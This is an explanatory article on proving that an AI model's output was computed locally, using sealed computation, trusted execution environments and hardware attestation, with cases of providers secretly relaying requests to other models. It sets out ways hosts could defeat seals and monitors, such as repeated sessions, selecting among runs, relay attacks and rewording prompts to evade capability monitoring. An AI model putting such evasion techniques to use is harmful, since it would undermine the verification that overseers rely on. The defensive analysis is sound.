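# Proving that no outside computation influenced a workload's output

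## What does it mean for nothing outside to have influenced an output?

A proof of locality is evidence that a computer produced an output without help from any computation outside a stated boundary. This computer security topic has become more important in practice with large language models, which most people use over a network, on machines they do not own and cannot inspect.

Suppose a company promises that a particular model, running on a particular chip in its own building, will answer a customer's prompt. The customer sends the prompt and receives a good answer a few seconds later. The customer can't tell from the answer whether the company ran the promised model or passed the prompt to a larger model in another country and returned that model's reply under its own name.

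In September 2026, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, accused its Chinese competitor Moonshot of doing this. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic had traced nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers. Anthropic said Moonshot had sent them through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mainly to Claude Opus, and had presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model. Moonshot declined to comment. Anthropic could notice the traffic because it ran the model that received the requests, whereas Kimi's customers could not see that part of the process.

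In September 2024, users of a new model called Reflection 70B noticed that some of its replies seemed to refer to Claude and suspected that the service was relaying Claude's output. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive ran the service, denied it and about a month later published the model's training data and weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves). VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports that a Reddit commenter replied that Chaudhary could have spent the month training a new model to imitate the suspicious behaviour, a possibility that nothing published after the event could rule out.

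### Parties and tools

The *host*, which papers on verification often call the prover, operates the hardware and may want to cheat. The *verifier* wants assurance that no outside computation influenced the output, and may be a customer, an auditor or a foreign government. The *workload* is the program that turns the input into the output. The verifier does not have to trust the workload or know its code.

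The *trust boundary* encloses the hardware and software that are allowed to influence the output. It can be drawn around a single chip, a server or a whole data centre, and it need not follow the walls of a building. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that run on a malicious host but call model services owned by other companies. They assume that each service on the agent's declared list behaves as specified, so their boundary in effect includes remote machines and excludes the host's own.

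A *hash* is a short string computed from data of any length. The hashes that matter here are collision resistant, meaning that it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. The host can therefore make a *commitment* by publishing the hash of some data now and revealing the data later, when anyone can check that the two match. If the data are easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, the host adds a random string before hashing so that an observer can't find the answer by hashing every candidate. A hash of the Reflection 70B weights, published on the day of release, would have answered the Reddit commenter, but it would not have shown that the service was running those weights.

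A *nonce* is a random number that the verifier puts in a request and expects to find in the reply, so that the host cannot pass off an old certificate as new. A *covert channel* is any unintended path that carries information. Even with every network cable unplugged, a host could delay each input by either one or two milliseconds, and a program inside could measure the gaps to receive one bit each time.

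### A definition

Let the verifier reveal the input $x$ at time $t_0$, and let the output $y$ become final at time $t_1$, for instance because the host has committed to it. Write $S$ for the state of everything inside the trust boundary just before $t_0$, including the program and the model's weights. Write $r$ for the declared randomness, meaning the random numbers that the program uses and that the host cannot choose at will. Finally, let $e$ stand for everything that reaches the inside from beyond the boundary between $t_0$ and $t_1$, apart from $x$ itself. Whatever the machinery really does, some function $F$ describes it:

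$$y = F(S, x, r, e)$$

The output has the property of *locality* if, for every other signal $e'$ that the outside could have sent,

$$F(S, x, r, e') = F(S, x, r, e).$$

In words, $y$ depends only on the prior state, the input and the declared randomness.

The definition needs a starting time $t_0$ because the claim would otherwise be false for every computer in use. A model's weights come from an earlier computation, which often ran for months on thousands of other chips and used text from all over the world. Someone else compiled the operating system. All of this shaped the answer. The definition allows these earlier influences as part of $S$ but excludes help that arrives once the question is known.

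That cut-off gives less assurance when the host can guess the question. If $x$ comes from a public list of exam questions, the host can compute the answers elsewhere the day before and store them in $S$, and the output will still be local. A nonce does not prevent this, because it makes the certificate fresh but does not make the question harder to predict.

The randomness $r$ must be declared in advance because a language model usually draws each word at random from a set of plausible ones, so many different answers would be legitimate. If $r$ were not fixed, someone outside the boundary could choose among those answers, and each would look like a normal draw. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) illustrates the same problem with a secret bit in place of the outside signal. It describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of the secret bit, choosing freely among them. The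 possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so a version of the system that always outputs the secret bit stays within the permitted behaviour even though it reveals the secret.

The definition covers what an output contains, not whether it is delivered. A host can always stop the workload, and Grigor and colleagues don't guarantee delivery either. But discarding results can be a form of influence. If the host runs the workload ten times and an outside party picks which answer to release, the released answer depends on the outsider's choice even if each run is local. Requiring the host to commit to the first answer prevents this.

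### Four claims

Locality is easy to confuse with three other things that a verifier might want to know.

| Claim | What has to be true | A case where it holds and another claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The output is what the declared program gives for this input | The host forwards the prompt to a second data centre that runs the same program, and returns its reply. The answer is correct but not local. |
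| Locality | No outside signal affected the output after the verifier revealed the input | An isolated machine runs a smaller model than the promised one. The answer is local but not correct. |
| Confidentiality | Nothing about the input or output leaked out | A machine that can receive radio but cannot transmit looks up its answer in a broadcast encyclopaedia. The prompt stays secret, but the answer is not local. |
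| Exclusivity | The hardware did no other work in that period | A chip works on one prompt and nothing else, while its power consumption lets an observer outside infer parts of the prompt. The work is exclusive but not confidential. |

An output is correct, in the sense used here, if the specified computation produces it. In *State of the Art Report*, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) define verifiable computation as a problem in which a verifier specifies a computation $f$, a prover returns $y$ with a proof, and the verifier checks that $y = f(x)$ with much less effort than running $f$ again. This check does not assess whether $f$ is a good program. A language model that invents a court case has computed its output correctly if the declared weights produce that text.

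Research on model substitution mostly concerns correctness in this sense. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the standard case, in which a provider advertises one model but may serve a smaller one from the same family, one from a different family or a fine-tuned variant. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor sees only the returned texts, and the provider swaps the model on each request with some probability $\rho$. Substitution is hard to detect when $\rho$ is small, because most replies are untouched, but the provider still saves money. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that such audits are limited because differences within a model family can be subtle and a provider can obscure them by editing the replies.

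Even a perfect audit of this sort would not establish locality, because a provider that secretly rents someone else's chips to run exactly the advertised model would pass. The audit also assesses a service across many requests, so it cannot verify any single answer.

Grigor and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their system authenticates outputs, meaning a verifier can check that an output is consistent with the agent's declared configuration. The stronger goal, which they say they have not reached, is that the host also cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means such as timing, suppression or side channels.

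Exclusivity matters mainly to an inspector. A chip could answer a prompt with no outside help and use its spare capacity to train a model that a treaty forbids. Locality would hold, but the inspector would learn nothing about the training.

### Noninterference and integrity

Security researchers have had a formal idea very close to locality since the early 1980s. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced *noninterference*: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Their test is a deletion. Take any sequence $w$ of commands to the system, strike out every command from the first group $G$, and compare what a user $u$ in the second group sees in the two cases. $G$ does not interfere if, for every $w$ and every such $u$,

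$$[[w]]_u = [[p_G(w)]]_u$$

where $w_u$ is the output to $u$ after $w$, and $p_G(w)$ is the sequence with $G$'s commands removed.

To get locality, let $G$ be everyone beyond the trust boundary after $t_0$, and let $u$ be the verifier reading $y$. If deleting the outside signals never changes the output, then any two outside signals lead to the same output, because each gives the output produced with no signal. Locality is weaker than full noninterference because it fixes $S$, $x$ and $r$ at their actual values, so a machine can satisfy it for one prompt but not another.

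Noninterference is best known as a way to define secrecy, where the worry is that secret activity affects public output. It can also define *integrity*, as the first example in Goguen and Meseguer's paper shows. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, then nobody can use them to change what that user reads from the file. Locality is also an integrity property, because the verifier is worried about outside influence on the workload.

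Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) assigns an integrity level to every program and every piece of data. Under its strict policy, a program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may modify only data at its own level or lower. Information can therefore pass through a chain of programs only to data at the same level as its source or lower. If the workload and its output have a high level and everything outside has a low one, no permitted chain leads from outside to the output.

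The same report contains two looser policies. The "low-water mark" policy lets a program read low-level data but then lowers the program to the level of that data, so the program can no longer modify anything above it. The "ring" policy lets a program read anything and leaves it to the program to guard against bad data, so it gives little assurance to a verifier who does not trust the workload. The strict policy is safer, but it forbids the workload to read an outside message even if the message would not have affected the output.

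### Why one transcript is not enough

Two workloads receive the prompt "Is 91 prime?" Workload A tries divisors, finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and answers no. Workload B waits for one bit from outside and, without doing any arithmetic, answers no if the bit is 0 and yes if it is 1.

| Outside bit | Workload A | Workload B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (what was sent) | no | no |
| 1 (what could have been sent) | no | yes |

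In the run that took place, both workloads gave the same correct output. They differ only in the second row, which describes a run that did not take place. A fuller log could record that a bit arrived, but that alone would not show whether the bit affected the output, because a workload may read a bit and then ignore it.

Clarkson and Schneider generalized this difficulty. They call the record of one execution a trace. Some security rules are properties of single traces, so each run can be checked separately. One example is the rule that a program never writes to the network after reading a file. Noninterference cannot be checked this way, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system could have produced. Clarkson and Schneider coined the word *hyperproperty* for requirements on whole sets of traces.

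Locality is a hyperproperty that two runs can refute if they have the same $S$, $x$ and $r$ but different outputs. Two matching runs prove very little, since the host may have tried only harmless signals. Testing every signal is infeasible, because even a 100-bit message has about $10^{30}$ possible values. Clarkson and Schneider show that one can instead reason about two copies of the system running side by side and prove that their outputs never differ. This requires a precise description of the system, which a host may not want to provide.

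### Three kinds of evidence

A verifier who sees only one run therefore needs another fact that covers the runs that did not happen. The equation for $y$ suggests where to look for it. An outside signal can change the output only if it reaches the workload, arrives in time to be used, and some part of the output is still undetermined when it arrives.

A *barrier* stops outside signals from reaching the workload. It may be a locked room with no cables, or a trusted component (a sealing agent) that cuts the workload off before releasing the input. A barrier suits secret or untrusted code because the verifier doesn't need to know what the workload would have done with an outside message. The proof then depends on the barrier blocking every channel, including covert ones.

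A *time limit* leaves the path to outside machines open but requires the output before a distant machine could reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the output arrives within one millisecond of the input's release, no machine more than 150 kilometres away can have supplied help that depends on $x$. Other help could still have been sent earlier. The limit rules out fewer machines as the work gets longer, and if an answer takes two seconds, a signal has time to reach any data centre on Earth and return.

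The remaining option is to *check* that the recorded inputs determine the output. The verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, reruns the declared program on the recorded $S$, $x$ and $r$, and accepts $y$ only if the result matches. An outside party can then cause a rejection but cannot get a different output accepted, unless the program can produce more than one result from the same inputs, for example because of rounding.

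A check of this kind shows that the text matches what a local run would have produced, but another machine may still have done the computation. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean makes a related distinction between information that flows from one place to another and information that two places merely share. The check is probably enough for a customer who wants the advertised model's answer, but it is not enough for an inspector who wants to know which chip did the work.

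## How can sealing a workload show that its answer was computed inside?

A permanent barrier is awkward for a service that takes requests from customers, because the machine needs a network connection to receive prompts and could use it to pass them on. *Sealed computation* is a protocol that cuts the workload off only while it works on a certified request. The workload stays online for requests that don't need a certificate. The protocol's designers wanted hosts to be able to show when and where a model produced an answer, on which chip and under what monitoring, without publishing the code that runs the model.

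### The protocol

The workload runs in a *container*, a package of software that the operating system can isolate from the rest of the machine. The sealing agent, which the designers call the embassy, runs beside it with operating-system privileges, so it can open and close the container's connections. Both run inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's operator. The user trusts the sealing agent but not the workload.

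The sealing agent publishes a "sealing session" key ahead of time. The user encrypts the prompt so that reading it takes both the workload's private key and a second key that only the agent holds. The designers do not prescribe a method, but a simple one is to encrypt the prompt with a random key $k$, pick a random string $a$ as long as $k$, and compute $b = k \oplus a$, which flips each bit of $k$ where $a$ has a 1. The user then encrypts $a$ to the workload and $b$ to the agent. Each string alone is random noise, but the two together give $k$.

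Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to review a contract, and the model needs four seconds. The request goes as follows, with invented but plausible times.

| Seconds | Event | Can the workload read the prompt? | Can it reach other machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | The user sends the encrypted prompt with a nonce | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | The workload receives it and asks the agent for a seal | No | Yes |
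| 0.10 | The agent closes the workload's connections | No | No |
| 0.11 | The agent hands over the missing key and a first signed statement | Yes | No |
| 4.11 | The workload finishes and gives the agent a hash of its output | Yes | No |
| 4.12 | The agent reopens the connections and hands over a second signed statement | Yes | Yes |
| 4.20 | The user receives the output and both statements | Yes | Yes |

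The first statement gives the time and place of sealing, and the second gives the time and place of unsealing and the hash of the output. Both contain the nonce and a set of *system measurements*, which are hashes of the software the machine has loaded. Together, the two statements form the certificate. The user checks the signatures and the nonce, checks that the output matches its hash, and compares the measurements with the published values for an unmodified agent and operating system.

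Until 0.10 seconds, the workload can contact other machines but can't read the prompt. From 0.11 seconds it can read the prompt but can't contact other machines. From 4.12 seconds it can do both, but it is too late to change the answer, because any other text would have a different hash. In the definition's notation, $t_0$ is 0.11 and $t_1$ is 4.11. The agent has to act in this order. If it released the key before closing the connections, or reopened them before recording the hash, the workload could read the prompt and get outside help before its answer was fixed.

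Commercial systems already commonly make the release of a key conditional on a check. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that releases the key to a model's weights only after the machine has proved its integrity cryptographically. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a similar standard from the company OPAQUE, in which a key broker compares a measurement of the running workload with conditions approved by the model's builder and withholds the key if they don't match. In both designs, release depends on which software is running, whereas the sealing agent will give the key to any software that it has first cut off from outside communication. This difference matters for locality because the NVIDIA design does not cover network security outside the enclave, and approved software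 with a network connection could still query another machine.

### Removing one part at a time

If the user encrypts the prompt to the workload alone, the workload can read it at 0.05 seconds, get an answer from a larger model elsewhere, and only then request a seal. The agent would correctly certify a session in which the workload did nothing but hash text it already had.

Without the inward seal, the workload could use outside computation at any time between 0.11 and 4.11 seconds. The statements would still carry valid signatures and a matching hash, but they would show only when the output became final.

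The hash prevents the host from replacing the answer after the session. Without it, the host could let the workload finish, discard the result, and send the customer a better answer obtained from outside. The certificate would still show that a sealed session took place, but it would not connect that session to the text the customer received.

Without the nonce, the host could reuse a certificate. If two customers ask the same question within a minute of each other, the host could run one sealed session and send both the same output and statements. A customer who checks the signed times could detect a certificate older than the request, if the clock is accurate, but not one the host had just obtained for someone else.

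### Inward and outward seals

The designers describe three settings for the seal:

- An *inward* seal stops information from entering while it is active.
- A *weak outward* seal stops information from leaving while it is active.
- A *strong outward* seal also stops the workload from carrying out later what it learned inside. The agent can do this by saving a copy of the container's memory just before sealing and restoring that copy at the end.

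Within a single session, showing that the answer was computed inside depends on the inward seal, which stops information from entering. With only this seal, the workload could send the prompt to outside data centres, but their replies could not reach it in time to affect the answer. A seal that only stopped information from leaving would keep the prompt secret, but the workload could still take its answer from outside, as in the broadcast encyclopaedia example.

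Blocking only incoming data is hard. The designers suggest blocking all inbound connections to the container, but this still lets in replies to outbound requests, because they arrive over connections the workload opened. The agent therefore has to block incoming data on every connection, which also makes most outbound traffic fail because the sender never receives acknowledgements. The agent also has to deal with covert channels, such as a host slowing the processor at chosen moments.

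Outward sealing can also let an untrusted workload handle sensitive material. The designers intend it for tests in which a model works with dangerous knowledge so that researchers can study what it can do. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains why an enclave alone is not enough for this. The enclave hides its contents from the cloud provider and signs a hash of the software it runs, but software that the user can neither inspect nor trust might still copy the user's data out. The paper therefore requires everything inside the enclave to be open source or otherwise trusted. With an outward seal, the workload could stay secret, and only the software that enforces the seal would need inspection.

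### Running the same request twice

The argument for the protocol assumes that the workload could not read the prompt before the seal. This holds for the first session on a given prompt, but a host may be able to arrange a second session on the same prompt.

Suppose the workload requests a seal at 0.10 seconds, decrypts the prompt, stores it, and immediately commits to the hash of an empty text. The agent unseals the workload, which now has both the prompt and a network connection. It sends the prompt to a larger model in another country and has the reply by the ninth second. It then presents the same encrypted request to the agent. The agent seals the workload again, supplies the same key, and records the hash of the larger model's reply. The user receives that reply with a certificate that has the right nonce, valid signatures, a matching hash and the expected measurements.

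Everything in this certificate is true, since the workload was cut off throughout the second session and did commit to this output. But the real $t_0$ was in the first session, when the prompt first became readable, and the outside model's reply arrived between then and the final commitment. The host can bring in the entire answer this way. The nonce does not prevent this because both sessions belong to the same request, and the user sees only one certificate.

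The user might notice that the certified session began nine seconds after the request. But requests to a busy service often wait in a queue without any cheating, and a helper in the next building could answer much faster than one abroad.

Nothing the designers require would rule this out. The name "sealing session" key suggests one key per session, but they do not say that the agent must refuse to release a key a second time. They treat strong outward sealing as an option for sensitive data and call only inward sealing essential to a proof of locality. The protocol as they describe it therefore has a gap, which either of two changes could close.

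The agent could make keys single-use by publishing a stock of them, releasing each one once, and then destroying it. A second session on the same request would fail because nobody could supply the destroyed key. Single-use keys would also protect other customers. If several customers have encrypted prompts with the same public key and the agent hands over the matching private session key, then in the first session the workload can read all of their prompts while it is online.

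The certificate would also have to identify the key. Otherwise, the host could learn the prompt and nonce in a first session and get an answer from outside. It could then pose as a new customer and send its own workload a dummy request with the same nonce under a different key. The workload would commit to the outside answer, and the real customer would accept the resulting certificate, because nothing else in the designers' statements ties them to one request.

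Signing the prompt as well would not be enough. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the final signature covers the instructions to the model, a hash of each private input, the identity of the model and the output. This establishes more than the sealing agent's statements do, because it connects the answer to a particular model and question. But a host that has already seen the question could encrypt the same text under a new key and obtain a signature over the same hash. Naming the key the user chose, or signing a hash of the user's original encrypted message, would prevent this.

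According to Help Net Security, a workload under OPAQUE's standard requests a single-use challenge from the key broker, and the hardware's evidence has to include it. This stops a host from presenting old evidence, but it does not limit how often a workload may obtain the key. Repeated access is reasonable for model weights, which a customer has to load many times. But a prompt that must stay unreadable until the seal is in place needs a key that the agent gives out only once.

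Single-use keys leave two practical problems. The host must not be able to restore an earlier copy of the agent's memory that still contains a destroyed key. And if the host reports a crash, the user would have to ask a different question rather than resend the same prompt under a new key, because the host may already have read that prompt.

**Strong outward sealing.** If the agent returns the container's memory to its original state after every session, this erases the prompt and leaves the host with nothing to send to an outside machine. A second session would then be no more dangerous than the first. The agent also has to restore disks and the memory of any attached chips, and it has to do all of this even when a session fails.

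The output must also be protected, because a dishonest workload could copy the prompt into it. In the protocol, the workload delivers its own output, which it could not do after losing its memory. The agent would have to keep the output, encrypt it to the user, and send it instead. The host could still learn something from the message's length or timing, unless the agent pads messages to a standard length and releases them on a fixed schedule.

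### Choosing among many runs

A host that runs the same request many times and lets an outsider pick the answer gives that outsider some influence, even if every session is perfectly isolated. With $N$ runs, the outsider replies with a number from 1 to $N$, which can carry at most

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits},$$

so a choice among 1,024 runs gives the outsider up to 10 bits of influence over the answer.

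Ten bits are far too few to encode a paragraph, but they can be enough to change what a user concludes about a model. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the outsider can recognise the solution. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The user would probably receive a correct solution with a valid certificate and think the model much better than it is. If a program inside the trust boundary made the same selection, the answer would be local, but the user might still want to know that it was selected from 1,000 runs.

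Each additional bit doubles the number of sessions a host needs. Getting 20 bits would take about a million sessions, which at four seconds each would occupy one machine for 48 days. A host with many idle machines could finish sooner if the same key worked on all of them.

Single-use keys reduce $N$ to 1 for each request. The host can still withhold an answer it dislikes, and it gets another draw if the user tries again. Strong outward sealing does not limit the number of runs, but if the agent encrypts the outputs, the outsider has to choose without reading them. Fixing the model's random numbers in advance would make selection pointless, because every run would produce the same text.

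### Time, place and chip identity

The designers also want the certificate to support claims about when, where and on which chips the computation ran. The agent can take the times of sealing and unsealing from a clock that reveals tampering. It can estimate its location from how long signals take to reach servers in known places, and it can read the identification numbers that manufacturers burn into chips.

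All of these describe the session or the enclave as a whole, so they give only upper bounds on what the workload did. In the contract example, the model had four seconds, but it might have been idle for most of that time and then returned a string stored the day before. If the enclave contains eight chips, the workload may have used one or none. The designers say that the agent can claim only that the workload used *at most* this hardware.

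Such a limit is still useful. If the enclave has a single chip that performs at most $10^{15}$ operations per second, that chip can have contributed no more than $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations to the answer after the prompt became readable. A host can lower the limit by giving the workload fewer chips or a shorter session.

The seal shows that nobody outside computed the answer after the key's release, but not that a machine inside did, because the host may have prepared the answer in advance. A user can sometimes rule this out by choosing the right question. If the user multiplies two large random primes and sends only the product, nobody can have stored the factors in advance. Since the seal excludes every outside machine, a correct reply means that a machine inside factored the product after the key's release. Ordinary prompts seldom allow such a firm conclusion, since the user can't tell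 how much of a good answer the host had prepared.

The agent might also observe the computation directly. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The designers say they have worked out how to find these numbers in a running workload's memory without knowing the model's architecture. An agent that read them during a session could estimate which capabilities the model had used, such as knowledge of dangerous chemistry. If users saw the estimate for every prompt, they could keep rewording a prompt until the agent failed to detect the capability. The designers therefore suggest that the agent certify only that it has updated a running total, which authorised parties could read later. This would be evidence of what happened inside the seal, but its value would depend on how well researchers can interpret activations.

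### Who checks the seal?

A user can't be more confident in the answer than in the sealing agent. The designers make three assumptions about the agent and the operating system. The first is that neither was written to deceive the user, and the designers would publish the code of both so that anyone can examine it. The second is that outside attackers haven't altered them. Each stage of the machine's start-up records a hash of the next, so a change should appear in the hashes, and the container must be strong enough to keep a hostile workload from breaking out and attacking the agent. The third is that the host hasn't altered them. A host with full control of a machine could report the expected hashes while running something else. The protocol relies on the TEE to prevent that, although attackers have repeatedly found flaws in TEEs.

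*Sealed Computation* (Abdullah, Freiling and colleagues, 2019) offers a different way to support this trust and a more general definition of the term. Its example is car insurance priced by how a customer drives. Drivers want to hide their data from the insurer and from the cloud company that processes it, and the firm that wrote the scoring software wants to keep its code secret. In the definition, one party provides a physical container and another seals its software inside. The arrangement must meet four requirements, which overlap only partly with what the temporary seal provides.

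| Requirement | Meaning in the 2019 definition | Temporary seal |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing | After sealing, neither party can access the code or data, except through a defined interface | The agent closes the workload's connections for one session |
| Attestation | The container can prove that it runs this software, with evidence unique to each sealing | The statements identify the agent and operating system, but the workload can be anything |
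| Black-box | Nobody learns more about the program's internal state than the interface gives away | This needs an outward seal |
| Tamper-resistance | Any use that violates the interface ends the program and destroys the container, so that nobody can recover its contents | The TEE resists tampering, but the protocol does not provide for destruction |

The definition alone does not guarantee locality, because it restricts the program to its declared interface, and that interface could allow web searches. A proof of locality would require an interface that allows no input between the prompt and the answer.

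Its attestation requirement is relevant to the problem of repeated sessions because sealing the same software in the same container again must produce different evidence. Abdullah and colleagues note that a user can set up a confidential channel to the sealed program. If the user ties that channel to one particular sealing and sends the prompt through it, the host can't feed the prompt to a later sealing. The program must also refuse to answer the same request twice within one sealing.

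Abdullah and colleagues point out that sealing guarantees nothing about what happened beforehand, and that a user can't verify from outside whether the container really seals. They therefore add an auditor, who examines the software and the container before the service starts. The software's supplier and the container's maker watch the auditor in turn, to make sure that the auditor does not add anything. Write $A$, $P$ and $C$ for the statements that the auditor, the software's supplier and the container's maker are honest. The system is then secure if

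$$A \lor (P \land C).$$

An honest auditor would catch a dishonest supplier or maker, and if both of those are honest, they would catch a dishonest auditor. The scheme can fail if the auditor colludes with either of them. The formula does not include the company that operates the machines, because the container is supposed to keep the company out whether or not it is honest.

This is attractive where the verifier and the host distrust each other, as two governments might, but it places heavy demands on the host. The auditor has to read the software, which a company with a secret model may refuse to allow. Under the temporary seal, an auditor could examine only the agent, the operating system and the hardware, and not the workload. The auditor and the container's maker must also be present whenever anyone restarts, maintains or changes the system. That would be expensive in a data centre with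 thousands of servers, but without them there, a host might use a restart to bring back an old copy of the agent and its used keys.

Abdullah and colleagues call their scheme idealised. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify large software against its specification, and that finished chips are opaque and inspecting them takes complex equipment. They also wanted the auditor and the container's maker each to place a secret key in the same container, so that neither could forge its evidence alone. To their knowledge, no trusted hardware available at the time supported this.

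## What does hardware attestation add to a seal?

*Attestation* is the usual way to show that the host's machine is running the real sealing agent. The processor signs a statement about which software it has loaded, using a key that the host should not be able to read. The user can then check that the statements came from the published agent.

### From power-on to a signature

During start-up, each stage adds its hash of the next one to a protected register. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only *extend* it, which replaces the old value $R$ with

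$$R' = H(R \,\|\, H(c)),$$

where $c$ is the code about to run, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. This is called *measured boot*. Suppose the firmware loads an operating system, which loads the sealing agent. A modified operating system could record a false hash for the agent, but by then the firmware has already recorded the modified system's own hash, and no later extension can bring the register back to the expected value. The first stage is an exception, because nothing comes before it to measure it, and the verifier has to trust it.

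*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of this arrangement. In the older form, a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), holds the registers. In the newer form, the processor keeps registers for a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete guest system whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's software. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel also sells an older technology, SGX, that protects a single program.

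On a TDX machine, the signature comes from a chain of keys:

1. The processor reports the virtual machine's measurements, together with 64 bytes that the software inside can choose.
2. A small program supplied by Intel, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it with an attestation key.
3. Another Intel program vouches for the attestation key by signing it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which it derives from secrets in the processor.
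4. A certificate from Intel confirms that the PCK belongs to a genuine Intel processor.

The verifier needs only Intel's public key to check the whole chain. To connect the chain to the seal, the sealing agent can create a key pair at start-up and fill the 64 free bytes with a hash of the verifier's nonce and the agent's public key. The verifier then knows that the attested agent holds the matching private key, which the agent can use to sign the sealing and unsealing statements.

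### What the signature covers

An attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded particular code. It does not show what that code received over the network afterwards.

Suppose two enclaves run the same language model. The first reads nothing from the network between receiving a prompt and returning the text. The second fetches search results from an outside address and adds them to the prompt. Both produce valid attestations, and the second enclave's attestation would stay valid even if the address led to a larger model that wrote the whole answer. A verifier can tell the two apart only by reading the code, or relying on someone who has, and confirming that the code produces the attested hash. The same applies to the AI services that already supply attestations to their customers.

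A verifier who can read all the code can also work out how the machine would have responded to other outside signals, which a single run can't show. If the workload is secret, the verifier can read only the agent and the operating system, and attestation shows that the machine loaded them.

The measurements must also cover everything the machine might run as code. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest system runs with access to its private memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so its cloud customers have nothing to compare them with. A host could use such a program to bring outside data into a sealed container while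 every published hash still matched.

### GPUs and their links

Large language models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), so a seal around the main processor alone would leave most of the computation outside. Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined how NVIDIA extends protection to its H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor to provide this protection. NVIDIA burns a unique key into the GPU during manufacture, and evidence suggests that a dedicated security processor on the GPU signs the attestation report. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on session keys and use them to protect data crossing the link between them, which the host could otherwise read or alter.

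A seal holds only if this protection covers every kind of traffic on the link. Gu and colleagues tested the paths separately because NVIDIA built the system on older components that each move data in their own way. They reported several security findings to the company. Most of the software is closed, so the researchers had to infer parts of the design from patents and intercepted messages. A user who wants to know whether the GPU accepts any other input therefore has to rely largely on NVIDIA.

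The researchers' server had eight GPUs, but its confidential mode did not support using several together, so they tested only one. Many models need more than one GPU, and each link between GPUs is another path by which outside information could enter. The verifier therefore has to know what each link connects to.

Network data passes through a buffer in ordinary memory that the host can write to at any time, so the sealing agent must keep the workload from reading that buffer during a session. Attestation also doesn't stop the host from signalling by slowing the processor.

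### Which machine signed?

A genuine attestation can come from the wrong machine. Suppose a customer sends a challenge to machine A, which the host has tampered with. Machine A forwards the challenge to machine B, which runs the real sealing agent, and returns B's signed reply as its own. The challenge's nonce does not prevent this because B will sign any nonce it receives. Bryan Parno described this in 2008 as the *cuckoo attack*, also called a relay attack.

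Encrypting the prompt to the key in the attestation defeats the simplest version. Machine A then can't read the prompt, so B has to process it, and the resulting certificate correctly describes what B did. But the customer still doesn't know where B is or who can open its case. The host may also combine evidence from several machines. In the "mix-and-match" attack that Rezabek and colleagues describe, an attacker runs a confidential virtual machine locally but forwards the TPM's part of the exchange to an honest machine in a cloud data centre. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that they could present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own.

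The Ritual developer gives an example of the location problem. Google publishes the firmware it uses for confidential virtual machines, and anyone with a suitable Intel server can run it at home. The resulting attestation looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 add evidence about who controls the machine.

*Data Center Execution Assurance*, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, combines the processor's attestation with a signed record from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Both cover parts of the same start-up process, so their measurements should agree, and a record from another machine should not match. When a tenant rents a whole server and controls its software, the design adds another link. The physical TPM releases the key that signs the record only if the host's software matches its expected measurements, and the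 virtual machine includes a hash of the corresponding public key in its own attestation.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme that needs no TPM. Each processor has a unique chip ID, and the organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate for that ID. The verifier checks that the ID in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, this added about 5 milliseconds to verification, whereas Rezabek and colleagues reported that obtaining a record took about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one.

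| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through the TPM's certificate | Needs a TPM, and the prototype runs only on Intel TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that owns the machine | The verifier has to trust that organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
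| AMD's cloud-specific signing key | AMD, for registered cloud providers | SEV-SNP only |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a shared register | Members may have to inspect each machine in person |

Whether these schemes help depends on who the host is. If a small company rents servers from Google, its customers may distrust the company but believe Google would not open a server to help it cheat. Rezabek and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they treat the data centre as a disinterested third party with a reputation to lose. But if an AI developer owns its data centre, an ownership certificate shows only that the machine belongs to the party under suspicion. An inspector from a rival government would have the same problem.

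### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three inexpensive attacks on TEEs. Each used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot.

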